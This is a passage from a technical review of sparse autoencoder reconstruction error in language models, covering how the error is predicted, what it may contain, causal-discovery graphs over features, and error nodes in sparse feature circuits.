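The plain increase in loss is easier to interpret, but it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so it misses changes that affect only the probabilities of other tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two output distributions detects these changes and is the better measure for explaining what the original model does. Neither measure shows which feature or edge in a graph the error affects.

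### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues used linear regressions to study the reconstruction error of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The results suggested that the error is not just random noise. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 positions of each, because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations, of which they used 150,000 to fit the regressions and the rest to test them.

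A linear probe could predict 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length, which is surprising because squared length is a quadratic function. The researchers' explanation is that a linear probe can predict the squared length of an error made of many features that are nearly orthogonal, seldom active together and fairly constant in strength. For example, suppose the error contains two orthogonal features, with strengths 2 and 3 when active. The squared length is 4 when only the first is active, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. A linear probe with weights 2 and 3 gives exactly these values.

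A linear map predicted 15–72% of the variance of the error vector itself ($R^2$), and this share fell as dictionaries grew wider or used more features at once. The map was doing more than correcting for shrinkage, the tendency of Gemma Scope reconstructions to be about 10% shorter than the activations. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of around 0.5 with the activation, whereas correcting only for shrinkage would give a value near 1.

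Wider SAEs also tend to have high error on the same tokens as narrower ones. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a constant multiple of a smaller SAE's squared error on a token was a good predictor of a larger SAE's error on that token.

### Linear and nonlinear error

The regression for the error vector splits the error into linear error, which the best linear map predicts from the activation, and nonlinear error, which is the remainder. Engels and colleagues found that, at a middle layer and with the number of active features held fixed, widening the dictionary reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. Allowing more features to be active at once reduced the nonlinear error.

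Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had found that an SAE's squared error falls with width as a power law plus a constant, which suggests a floor that widening the SAE would not remove. Engels and colleagues extrapolated their own curves for Gemma 2 9B to larger widths. The total error leveled off somewhat above the nonlinear error, so on this projection some linear error would remain too. Both floors are extrapolations from existing SAEs to wider ones that have not been trained, at a fixed sparsity. Shi and colleagues consider the origin of the constant unresolved.

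To test whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind, Engels and colleagues took one SAE in which the two were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on linear error had an FVU of about 0.54, and the one trained on nonlinear error had an FVU of about 0.59. A language model then wrote a description of each new feature and used that description to predict where the feature would be active. It did about five percentage points better on features from the linear error. The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation.

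These differences all point the same way, but they are modest. An SAE could still explain about 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so linear directions can describe part of it. "Nonlinear" means only that a linear function of the activation does not predict the error.

The nonlinear error also affects the model's performance. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part may have contributed slightly more than its share.

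### Why predictable does not mean confounding

An error can be predictable without confounding anything. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $p$ and $q$, which are independent in ordinary text, and a dictionary has learned only $p$. The error is then $q$, which a linear map can predict perfectly from the activation. Because $q$ is independent of $p$, it does not confound the effect of $p$ on a later feature that depends on both, and only adds noise.

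In fact a well-trained dictionary can hardly avoid a predictable error. Hold the feature activations fixed, and choosing the decoder's directions to minimize the squared error is an ordinary regression of $x$ on those activations. What a regression leaves over is uncorrelated with its inputs. So if training has fully optimized the decoder, and no penalty has shrunk the activations, the error is uncorrelated with every feature in the dictionary over the training data. Write $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction, so that $x = \hat{x} + e$. Then

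$$\mathrm{Cov}(e, x) = \mathrm{Cov}(e, \hat{x}) + \Sigma_e = \Sigma_e.$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}(e, x)$ is not zero, so a linear map must predict some of $e$ from $x$. The reverse case is more worrying, because if no linear map could predict any of $e$ from $x$, $\mathrm{Cov}(e, \hat{x})$ would equal $-\Sigma_e$ and the error would covary with the features. A low $R^2$ therefore does not rule out omitted-variable bias.

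A predictable error can still confound a graph in two ways. First, two later features may both read $q$, which gives them a hidden common cause, as J and K had. Second, $p$ and $q$ may be independent in general text but correlated on the narrow set of prompts that a circuit graph usually concerns. For example, if the prompts are chosen so that the subject is sometimes singular and sometimes plural, both coordinates may vary with the subject's number, and the error then covaries with the feature, as E did with A.

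The error $e$ and the directions $u_j$ along which later features read the stream are available on every prompt, so a researcher can check for this directly by calculating how $u_j \cdot e$ covaries with each feature and with $u_k \cdot e$ on the graph's own prompts. A large covariance would identify which edges are at risk, although it would not prove that they are wrong. An $R^2$ averaged over general text cannot identify these edges.

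Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from SAE reconstructions of the attention outputs, MLP outputs and preceding residual stream that feed into that layer. These reconstructions explained between 6% and 10% of the error's variance. They think this may be useful for circuit analysis, since it connects some of the error to features already in the graph.

It also suggests that adjusting for upstream features will remove little of the confounding from a shared error. Adjusting for S, which explained a fifth of the error, barely changed the false slope between J and K, and adjusting for features that explain only a tenth would change it less. The regressions were linear and used one component at a time, at one layer, so all the earlier features together might explain more of the error.

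### What might be in it

Engels and colleagues propose a model in which the error has three parts:

$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i\,\text{absent}} w_i y_i}_{\text{features not learned}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Dense}(x)}_{\text{structure that is not sparse}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\,\text{learned}} (w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i)}_{\text{introduced by the dictionary}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the direction of a feature the network actually uses, $w_i$ is its strength, and the hats mark the dictionary's versions. The dense part could be noise, or nonlinear structure that does not fit into a few directions. Nobody can observe these terms separately in a real model, because that would require knowing the true features.

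A feature that the dictionary has not learned is a variable that the causal graph omits, and it can be a mediator or a common cause. An introduced error may be only a mistake in the value of a variable that the graph already contains. If a feature has strength 3 and the dictionary gives it 2.7, the missing 0.3 lies along the same direction and varies with the feature. Leaving it out makes the feature's outgoing edges 10% too weak but doesn't hide a separate causal path.

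### Features not yet learned

There is good evidence that dictionaries leave real features out. In an example that O'Neill and colleagues cite from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, the model could list all the London boroughs when asked, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. A dictionary of fixed size learns common concepts first, so it may have no feature for a borough that seldom comes up.

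If this is the main source of error, a dictionary trained on a narrower subject should have a smaller reconstruction error. O'Neill and colleagues tested this with about 195,000 medical questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity, and less of their remaining error was linear.

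The linear error dropped, as we would expect if it consists largely of missing features. However, the comparison favors the medical SAEs, because the evaluation used the kind of text they were trained on, while Gemma Scope's dictionaries had to cover every subject. The comparison also provides little evidence about the nonlinear error, which remained. O'Neill and colleagues conclude by suggesting that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. This goes further than the evidence, because a small error on medical text could still contain the one variable needed in a particular graph.

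### Curved structure

Some concepts cannot be captured by a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, years, temperatures and colors. The activations for such a concept lie on a low-dimensional curved surface, called a manifold. Days of the week, for instance, form a loop. When the researchers moved an activation smoothly from the center of the "Wednesday" examples to the center of the "Thursday" examples, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the model appears to use this shape.

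A dictionary of straight directions can reconstruct some curved structure without error. A circle, for example, lies in a plane, so four features, one for each end of the two axes, can reconstruct every point of it exactly, with at most two active at once. Shi and colleagues make the general point that curvature alone does not establish an error floor.

The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained mostly spread each manifold over many features. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features that respond to the last digit and others that respond to the decade. The features overlapped, and reconstructing the manifold well took many more of them than it has dimensions. One variable would then appear in a graph as many nodes, which makes the graph hard to read, though the graph still includes the variable. A small reconstruction error therefore does not show that a dictionary has found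 the network's own variables.

Manifolds might still increase the error indirectly, by using up features that rarer concepts need. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocating a limited number of features. A concept that is either present or absent needs only one feature, but each extra feature on a manifold may reduce the loss a little more. If the manifold is common enough, the dictionary reaches a lower loss by adding features there than by learning a rare concept.

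In their model the $i$-th most common concept appears with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a concept that has $n$ features is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts that a dictionary of $N$ features discovers grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$ the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary with ten times as many features would represent only five times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up so much capacity that a dictionary with 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts. The concepts it didn't learn would remain in the reconstruction error.

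Whether real dictionaries behave like this is unknown, and Michaud and colleagues give good reason to doubt it. They measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05 on artificial data where every point lay at the same distance from the origin. When they let the distance vary, as it would if a concept could vary in strength, adding features beyond about two per dimension hardly improved the SAEs. They also did not find many nearly parallel features in the Gemma Scope dictionaries they examined, though very fine coverage would produce them. Bhalla and colleagues show that real SAEs use more features on manifolds than they strictly need, but not that rarer concepts go missing as a result.

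### Errors that the dictionary introduces

Engels and colleagues suspect that nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes introduced by the SAE. To check whether their split could detect such mistakes, they treated an SAE's own reconstructions as activations, so that the true features were known, and passed them through the SAE again with some features masked. They added noise to the input to simulate dense structure, and noise to the output to simulate introduced error. Their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise and only 0.14 with the input noise.

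This supports the method, but on data that resemble its assumptions. The test did not behave as expected on activations built from random directions instead of SAE features. Independent noise also favors the method, because a real dictionary's errors may depend on the input in complicated ways.

They also tested whether the encoder caused the error. They kept the decoder's directions fixed and used a slower search to find better activations for each input. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, while the nonlinear part hardly changed. Suboptimal activations from the encoder therefore seem to explain only a little of the error, at least as far as this search could improve on them.

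In Qwen-2.5-7B, the training objective causes a good part of the error. Delisle and Tan trained standard SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. On tokens with massive activations, these SAEs used about 63 of their 64 active features to reconstruct the main direction. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error elsewhere fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models they tested. So the composition of the error can differ greatly between networks, and a finding about Gemma may not hold for Qwen.

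The most direct evidence is for missing features, and it concerns the linear error. It is less clear what the nonlinear error contains. To treat the nonlinear error as a harmless artifact, an author would need evidence from the model and prompts being studied.

### Is the error worse than random?

An error can confound a graph only if later layers respond to it. In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported a result that seemed to show they respond unusually strongly to SAE errors, which he called pathological. According to Engels and colleagues, he found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction raised the model's loss more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction.

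In later, separate studies with Jake Mendel and Daniel Lee, Stefan Heimersheim used a different baseline, moving the activation along the difference between two randomly chosen activations. SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful compared with this baseline.

The choice matters because most of a random step has no effect on later layers. Suppose, for illustration, that a residual stream has 1,000 dimensions, but activations vary in only 50 of them and later layers read only those 50. A random step then has, on average, 5% of its squared length in those dimensions. The difference between two activations lies entirely within them, and an SAE error probably lies almost entirely within them too, since it is made of pieces of real activations.

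In the follow-ups, an SAE error seems to do about as much harm as an equally large step toward a different real activation. The error therefore no longer looks pathological, but such a step can still change what the model computes, which is more worrying than reassuring for a circuit graph. These results are also averages over general text, and only ablating the error on a task's own prompts can show whether it matters to that task.

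### When removing the error helps

Zeng and colleagues report a result that seems to suggest the opposite. For each token, their method, ScopeSAE, uses a gradient to select the layer whose activation matters most to the prediction. It then trains one SAE on the selected activations, rather than on those of a fixed layer. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, replacing the selected activations with their reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20, while an ordinary SAE of the same size and sparsity raised it by 0.10. The loss also fell in three other models from the Llama and Qwen families.

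They traced the improvement to the direction of the error. The prediction gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation most increases the log probability of the next token. The average absolute cosine between the error and this gradient was 0.0103, below the 0.0176 expected of a random vector. The researchers then split the error into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the part along the gradient back to the reconstruction lowered the loss by a further 0.11, but adding the perpendicular part raised it by 0.33.

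The model responds strongly to this part of the error, whatever it contains. The 0.33 change in the loss is more than three times the change from removing the ordinary SAE's entire error. A direction at right angles to the gradient is irrelevant only for very small steps, and the error is a large step. This result therefore doesn't show that the error is mostly clutter, or that a graph is better off without it.

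A reconstruction can also improve the model's predictions without describing the model better. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 495 with ScopeSAE and 109 with the ordinary SAE, so ScopeSAE changed the model's behavior far more. When Zeng and colleagues retrained the decoder to match the original outputs, the divergence fell to 98, but the loss rose to 0.07 above the original. Before this retraining, the improvement came entirely from tokens that the model already predicted correctly, where the loss fell by 0.44, while on other tokens it rose by 0.14. The reconstruction seems to make the model more confident in its first choice, so explaining why the original model was less confident would require the part that ScopeSAE removed.

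The effect did not appear in SAEs trained at a fixed layer, the kind most circuit graphs use. Zeng and colleagues trained one at each of the model's 16 layers, and removing the error made the predictions worse at every layer, by 0.07 to 0.39.

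## Graphs learned from feature activations alone

A researcher can also build a graph without intervening on the network, by recording feature activations on many prompts and running a causal discovery algorithm on them. The algorithm infers a graph from how the features vary together. This approach needs causal sufficiency in the literal sense, because no intervention separates a feature from its usual causes. If an unrecorded variable drives two features, most of these algorithms will draw a false edge between them, like the one between J and K.

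### Fitting an acyclic graph

Let the table $C$ have one row per prompt and one column per feature. A common approach looks for a matrix of weights $W$ that predicts each feature as a weighted sum of the others, so that $C \approx CW$. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge from $i$ to $j$. The algorithm minimizes

$$\lVert C - CW\rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert W\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\, h(W),$$

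where the first term is the squared prediction error, the second pushes weak edges to zero, and the third penalizes cycles.

Comparing all acyclic graphs one by one is impractical, because their number grows faster than exponentially with the number of nodes. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced this search with a smooth function of the weights. For $M$ features,

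$$h(W) = \mathrm{tr}\big(e^{W\circ W}\big) - M,$$

where $W \circ W$ squares each entry. Expanding the exponential gives a sum over all routes that follow the arrows back to their starting point. Squaring stops positive and negative weights from cancelling, so $h$ is zero exactly when the graph has no cycle. For example, if two features predict each other with weights of 0.5 and 0.4, $h$ is about 0.04, and deleting either edge makes it zero.

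J and K each have a variance of 2 and share only the error E, which gives them a covariance of 1. With no edge between them, the average squared prediction error is 4. An edge of weight 0.5 in either direction lowers it to 3.5. Edges in both directions would lower it to 3, but a strong enough penalty on cycles rules that out, so the algorithm settles on one false edge.

Anyone who reads $W$ causally assumes that no common cause is missing and treats the part of each feature that the others fail to predict as an independent error term. But a network adds no noise of its own when it processes a fixed prompt, so the unpredicted part must come from nonlinearity or from things the table omits, including the reconstruction error.

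The direction of an edge rests on a further assumption, that all the noise terms have equal variance. If X and Y have correlation $r$, an edge from X to Y leaves a squared error of $\mathrm{Var}(X) + (1-r^2)\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, and the reverse edge swaps X and Y in this expression. Apart from the sparsity penalty, the algorithm therefore selects the arrow that points to the feature with the larger variance. This arrow is correct under the equal-variance assumption, but Ni warns that rescaling a variable can make the noise variances unequal without changing the causal graph. The scale of a feature is partly a convention, since doubling its activation and halving its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged. *Tearing Apart NOTEARS* (2022) uses such changes in variance to control which graph the algorithm returns.

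Yi, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, are more optimistic. They tested 12 algorithms on simulated data that violated the algorithms' assumptions. None of the 12 allows for hidden common causes, yet those that use a smooth penalty like $h$ performed fairly well in most scenarios, except when the researchers rescaled the variables. This is some reassurance when the recorded variables influence one another, but it doesn't help when they cannot.

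### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, apply this approach to GPT-2 Medium, an older 24-layer language model, to study which concepts influence which during multi-step reasoning. For each of three sets of reasoning questions, they took 300 questions and averaged the layer-12 residual stream over each question's tokens. They then trained an SAE with 256 features, exactly 13 of which are active on any question, and fitted a graph to the 64 most frequently active features. The three graphs have 226, 234 and 260 edges. The paper calls the algorithm DAGMA, a later method with a different penalty on cycles, but the penalty it prints is the $h$ above.

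The table omits 192 features as well as the reconstruction error, which is probably large. The paper gives no FVU, but the mean squared reconstruction error fell only from about 1.0 to 0.45 during training. If the activations had unit variance, the dictionary left about 45% of the variance unexplained.

The dictionary also affects the associations between features. Because exactly 13 features are active, one can become active only by displacing another, so features that are unrelated in the network may look negatively related. The training objective also penalizes covariance between features, which suppresses some of the associations the graph is supposed to explain.

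The most serious problem is that all 64 features come from the same layer. They cannot affect one another in the same forward pass, even at different tokens, because the network computes them all from earlier layers. Averaging over tokens doesn't change this. The prompt and earlier computation jointly cause the features, but neither is in the table, so no edge could represent a direct effect even if the dictionary had no reconstruction error.

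### What the Causal Fidelity Score measures

Meherab and colleagues validate their graphs with a Causal Fidelity Score. For each feature $i$, they set its column of activations $c_i$ in $C$ to zero, recalculate $CW$, and average the change over the features that $i$ points to. This intervenes on the fitted linear model and does not involve GPT-2. Column $j$ of $CW$ is the sum of $c_k W_{kj}$ over all features $k$, so the intervention changes it by exactly $c_i W_{ij}$. The measured effect is therefore the feature's activation times the weight the algorithm assigned, and a false edge adds as much to the score as a true one of the same weight.

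The score compares the 20 features that have the most outgoing edges with 20 random features. It takes the ratio of the two effects in each pair, caps it at 10, and averages the results. Causal Concept Graphs scored 5.65, compared with 3.38 for choosing features by variance, 2.48 for choosing them by activation size, and 1.03 for choosing them at random. But Causal Concept Graphs uses $W$ both to choose the features and to measure their effects, so a high score is not surprising.

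Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios hit the cap because random features often have no outgoing edges and so have zero effect. They therefore call the score a lower bound, which is correct for the uncapped ratio. But they also suggest drawing only random features that have outgoing edges, and that fairer comparison could well give a lower score. It is also unclear why random targets scored only 1.03, since they should often have hit the cap too.

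Removing the penalty on cycles lowered the score to 4.2, which the researchers take as evidence that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. But the lower score shows only that $W$ changed. It is also unclear whether the graphs are strictly acyclic. Their values of $h$ are between 0.0005 and 0.0006, which the researchers treat as zero. Two features that predict each other with weights of 0.15 would be enough to produce an $h$ of 0.0005, and any weight above 0.01 counts as an edge in the score.

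Meherab and colleagues list the linear model, the single layer, the single network and the simplified baselines among their limitations. They do not list missing common causes, though they do advise readers to treat the graphs as partial evidence. The graphs may still usefully summarize which concepts occur together in a given kind of question, and they can suggest pairs of features to test in the network.

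Such a summary doesn't need directed edges. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses undirected edges to connect SAE features that tend to be active on the same samples, and uses the resulting graph only to sort the features into 814 clusters. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) build a similar graph of 397 features from models of medical data, with edges marking strong correlations. In separate analyses, they test whether the features predict later disease, adjust for measured confounders, and check the results at other hospitals. Both projects can use these associations without making claims about their causes.

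### Other directed graphs over features

In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) learn a dictionary and a graph together from one layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Each feature depends linearly on other features at the same token, on features at up to 20 earlier tokens, and on independent noise. Their theory assumes that the features determine the activation exactly, so it does not allow for reconstruction error. In practice, their dictionary had a reconstruction loss of 0.0108, about the same as two ordinary SAEs (0.0097 and 0.0110).

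One of their strongest edges, with a weight of 0.81, runs from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that follow them. Another runs from "appeals" to "affirmed" in legal texts. These edges reflect real patterns in the text, but they do not show a route through the network. As in GPT-2, and for the same reason, a feature at an earlier token can't affect a feature in the same layer at a later token.

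An edge between two features could represent a real effect if the features came from different stages of a computation. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at three steps of models that generate an image by removing noise in steps, then connected the features with the PC algorithm. PC starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes the edge between any two that it finds to be independent given other variables. Features at an early step can affect features at a later one. The parts of the image that the SAEs fail to reconstruct can also affect later features, and PC does not account for them.

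Kong and colleagues also changed features in the running model. Steering one feature altered a cat's whole face, while steering another altered only the upper part. This is good evidence that the features control what the model draws, but weaker evidence for the edges, each of which predicts a change in a particular later feature. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) tests such predictions directly, drawing an edge only if removing a feature changes a feature in a later layer.

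### Allowing for hidden common causes

Some algorithms do not assume causal sufficiency. The best known is Fast Causal Inference (FCI), which, like PC, tests whether pairs of variables are independent given others. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* explains that FCI adds a stage of tests to remove false edges caused by hidden variables. Its output is a partial ancestral graph, in which each end of an edge has its own mark. An arrowhead at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end, a plain tail means that it does, and a circle means that the data do not determine which. An edge with two arrowheads, J ↔ K, means that neither variable causes the other and that they share a hidden common cause.

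Data could establish this if the earlier example had two more features: S, which affects only J, and T, which affects only K. If J caused K, S would normally be associated with K, but it isn't, so J does not cause K. Likewise, T is not associated with J, so K does not cause J. Yet J and K remain associated whatever recorded features we condition on, which leaves a hidden common cause as the explanation. Without S and T, FCI could only connect J and K by an edge with a circle at each end.

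Even a perfect result has less detail than an ordinary causal graph. It gives no effect sizes, and some of its marks may be circles. It can also leave out confounding. If A affects B and they also share a hidden cause, the correct output is a plain arrow from A to B, which does not show the hidden cause. Ni separates detecting confounding from identifying the confounder, and identifying it takes further assumptions. A two-headed edge could therefore indicate a shared reconstruction error, but a researcher could not tell from the edge alone whether the cause was that error or a feature left out of the table.

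### How often the algorithms find them

Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *FoundCause*, compared FCI with two neural networks trained to infer causal graphs from tables of data: CDFM and their own model, FoundCause. They hid some variables and tested how well each method identified which pairs of the remaining variables shared a hidden cause. Each cell below gives the percentage of confounded pairs the method found, followed by the percentage of the pairs it flagged that were confounded.

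| Data | FCI | CDFM | FoundCause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 simulated tasks like FoundCause's training data | 13.3 / 38.1 | 7.0 / 26.9 | 24.6 / 37.9 |
| 5 semi-synthetic networks, with variables that have several effects hidden | 14.3 / 48.0 | 9.6 / 26.7 | 18.9 / 25.3 |
| 14 benchmark datasets, with random variables hidden | 12.7 / 6.5 | 9.8 / 6.3 | 33.8 / 5.8 |

No method found more than about a third of the confounded pairs, and 94% of the pairs flagged by the method that found the most were not confounded. The task was hard partly because only 1.9% of the pairs in the benchmark datasets were confounded. FCI also cannot flag a pair in which one variable causes the other, but leaving such pairs out improved its results only slightly.

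In a more worrying control experiment, Blöbaum and colleagues gave FCI and FoundCause the complete tables, including every common cause, and both flagged almost the same share of pairs as before. A flag is therefore weak evidence that a common cause is missing.

Other simulations had similar results. In *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025), several methods were fairly precise about ordinary arrows in graphs of 20 variables but did poorly on two-headed edges. *LNML-based Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (2026) reports that confounded pairs were hard to identify even in graphs with five observed variables and one hidden one.

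Ordinary edges are also hard to recover. Blöbaum and colleagues scored methods on the directed edges they recovered from the complete benchmark datasets, using a measure that combines precision and coverage, with 1 as a perfect score. The method of Zheng and colleagues and the linear version of DAGMA both scored 0.309, barely above the 0.304 of a baseline that uses only correlations. FCI scored 0.463. None of these datasets contains SAE features, so the figures may not apply exactly to them. But Causal Concept Graphs had only 300 questions for 64 features, while the simulated tasks had 500 observations of 10 to 30 variables.

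### Deterministic relations

Neural networks pose a further problem for FCI. Like PC, it assumes faithfulness, which in causal discovery means that every independence in the data follows from the graph's structure. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) notes that randomly chosen parameters extremely rarely violate this assumption, but that deterministic variables often lead to violations.

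Reconstruction error is a deterministic function of the activation. Suppose a researcher adds the activation $x$ and the error $e$ to the table, along with a later feature $j$ that responds only to $e$. The true graph is $x \to e \to j$. But once $x$ is fixed, $e$ is constant and can't be associated with $j$, so there appears to be no edge between them. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) works through a chain of this form and shows that the PC algorithm deletes the true edge between the last two variables. The algorithm also deletes the edge between the first and last, which leaves $j$ with no recorded cause.

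Leaving $x$ out of the table helps only partly. The features and the error at one layer add up to $x$, so across all the tokens they determine everything in later layers. An algorithm that conditions on all of them will find every later feature constant, and therefore independent of everything else. Smaller sets of variables can also determine others. If an SAE has exactly 13 active features out of 256, knowing which of the first 255 are active reveals whether the last one is.

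The error is also a vector, with 1,024 coordinates in GPT-2 Medium, and some of them may nearly determine others. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that faithfulness can fail among the coordinates of a vector but still hold between whole vectors. Treating $e$ as a single variable might therefore avoid some false independences, though not those that arise because $x$ determines $e$. Some algorithms handle deterministic relations, but *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) notes that the earlier ones it reviews do not allow for hidden common causes. Learning a graph of features would require an algorithm that handles both.

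## Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

A researcher who can run and edit the network can add the reconstruction error to the graph as a node and estimate its effect just as for a feature, without having to infer hidden causes from recorded activations. Marks and colleagues introduced the first widely used version of this approach. In the final version of their paper, from 2025, they apply it to Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

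### Putting the dictionary inside the network

The method attaches an SAE to the output of every attention sublayer and MLP, and to the residual stream after every layer. As the model runs, the method rewrites each activation as its reconstruction plus the error $e$, which leaves the model's output unchanged. The method can then compute gradients separately for each feature activation $a_i$ and for the vector $e$, and each becomes a node at each token. A feature node is a single number, but an error node is a vector with 512 coordinates in Pythia-70M and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B.

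An error node's indirect effect has the same form as a feature's: it is how far the metric $m$ moves when the model runs on the first (clean) prompt of a pair but the error takes its value from the second (patch) prompt. Attribution patching is the simplest way to estimate this from gradients. It multiplies the change in a node by the gradient of $m$ with respect to that node:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

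For all nodes together, this needs only one forward pass per prompt and one backward pass.

At any one place in the network, these estimates add up neatly. The gradient for feature $i$ is $\nabla_x m \cdot d_i$ and the gradient for the error is $\nabla_x m$, so, writing $\Delta$ for the difference between the two prompts,

$$\sum_i (\nabla_x m \cdot d_i)\,\Delta a_i + \nabla_x m \cdot \Delta e = \nabla_x m \cdot \Delta x.$$

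The right-hand side is the estimate for the whole activation, so the error node's score is the part of the estimated effect that the features don't account for. In the earlier example with S, A, E and B, suppose $m$ is B and the second prompt raises S by one unit. A then gets a score of 1.0 and E gets 0.4, for a total effect of 1.4.

The gradient at one point can poorly predict the effect of a large change. If $m = a^2$ and $a$ goes from 0 to 1, the gradient at the start is zero, so attribution patching estimates an effect of zero, though the true effect is 1. Integrated gradients, a slower method, averages the gradient over several points between the two values. With the ten points Marks and colleagues use, it gives 1.1 here. They found attribution patching accurate for most features and errors, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated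 gradients.

They then average each node's score over the prompt pairs and drop the nodes, including error nodes, whose average is close to zero. An error that raises $m$ on half the pairs and lowers it equally on the rest would disappear from the graph. The absence of an error node at some layer therefore doesn't show that the dictionary was accurate there.

### Paths into and out of the error

The score of an edge from $u$ to $d$ is the part of $u$'s effect on $m$ that reaches $d$ directly and then continues to the output. With the nodes between $u$ and $d$ held at their clean values, the estimate is

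$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\cdot\; \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \;\cdot\; (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $d$ can be an error node, so error nodes have both incoming and outgoing edges, whereas in attribution graphs they have only outgoing ones. In the example, the graph would contain edges from S to E and from E to B. It would therefore show the route that a graph of features alone would miss, although nobody knows what E represents.

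Since $e$ is the activation minus the reconstruction, recomputing it after changing a feature would cancel the change, and every feature would appear to have no effect. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating $e$ as a constant when calculating the effects of features at the same place, which corresponds to the clean edit described earlier. For nodes further upstream, they let the gradient pass through the whole activation, so an early feature's score includes any effect that passes through later errors.

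Chaining edges through an error node is risky because the node combines many components of the error. Suppose an error has two coordinates. Feature $u$ changes the first, which affects the output directly, and feature $v$ changes the second, which affects a later feature $w$. The graph then has an edge from $u$ to the error and another from the error to $w$. Both edges are correct, but together they form a path from $u$ to $w$, even though changing $u$ never changes $w$.

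Keeping every feature and every error node at some layer restores the whole activation, which rules out hidden common causes from upstream. But an error node alone is not enough to show that a particular concept travels through the error. In their diagrams, Marks and colleagues label error nodes by their position or by the features they group them with, but these labels are only reasonable guesses about the nodes' roles.

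### Removing the errors from agreement circuits

Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The four kinds of sentence ranged from "The parents" to harder cases like "The athlete that the managers like", where another noun comes between the subject and its verb.

To evaluate a circuit $C$, they measured its faithfulness, the share of task performance that survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated:

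$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the metric for the full model, $m(C)$ is the metric when every node outside the circuit takes its average value over the dataset, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the metric when all nodes take their averages. If these are 5, 4 and 1, the faithfulness is 0.75. The researchers evaluated only the last two thirds of each circuit, because early nodes often respond to specific words and the test sentences contained different words from the sentences used to find the circuit.

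Sparse feature circuits preserved most of the performance with about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of individual neurons, which have no error nodes, needed around 1,500 and 50,000 nodes respectively to preserve half of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found that about 100 MLP neurons can control behavior on this benchmark, so the gap was partly due to which neurons were used and how they were selected.

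Marks and colleagues point out that the comparison is unfair because an error node carries much more information than a neuron. If none of a dictionary's features were ever active, the error would be the entire activation (apart from the constant offset), and a circuit made only of error nodes would have few nodes and a faithfulness of 1. A high faithfulness score is therefore little evidence that the features explain anything unless one also knows how much the error nodes contribute. One could instead search over features alone. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, for example, optimizes a binary mask over the features to select which ones to keep.

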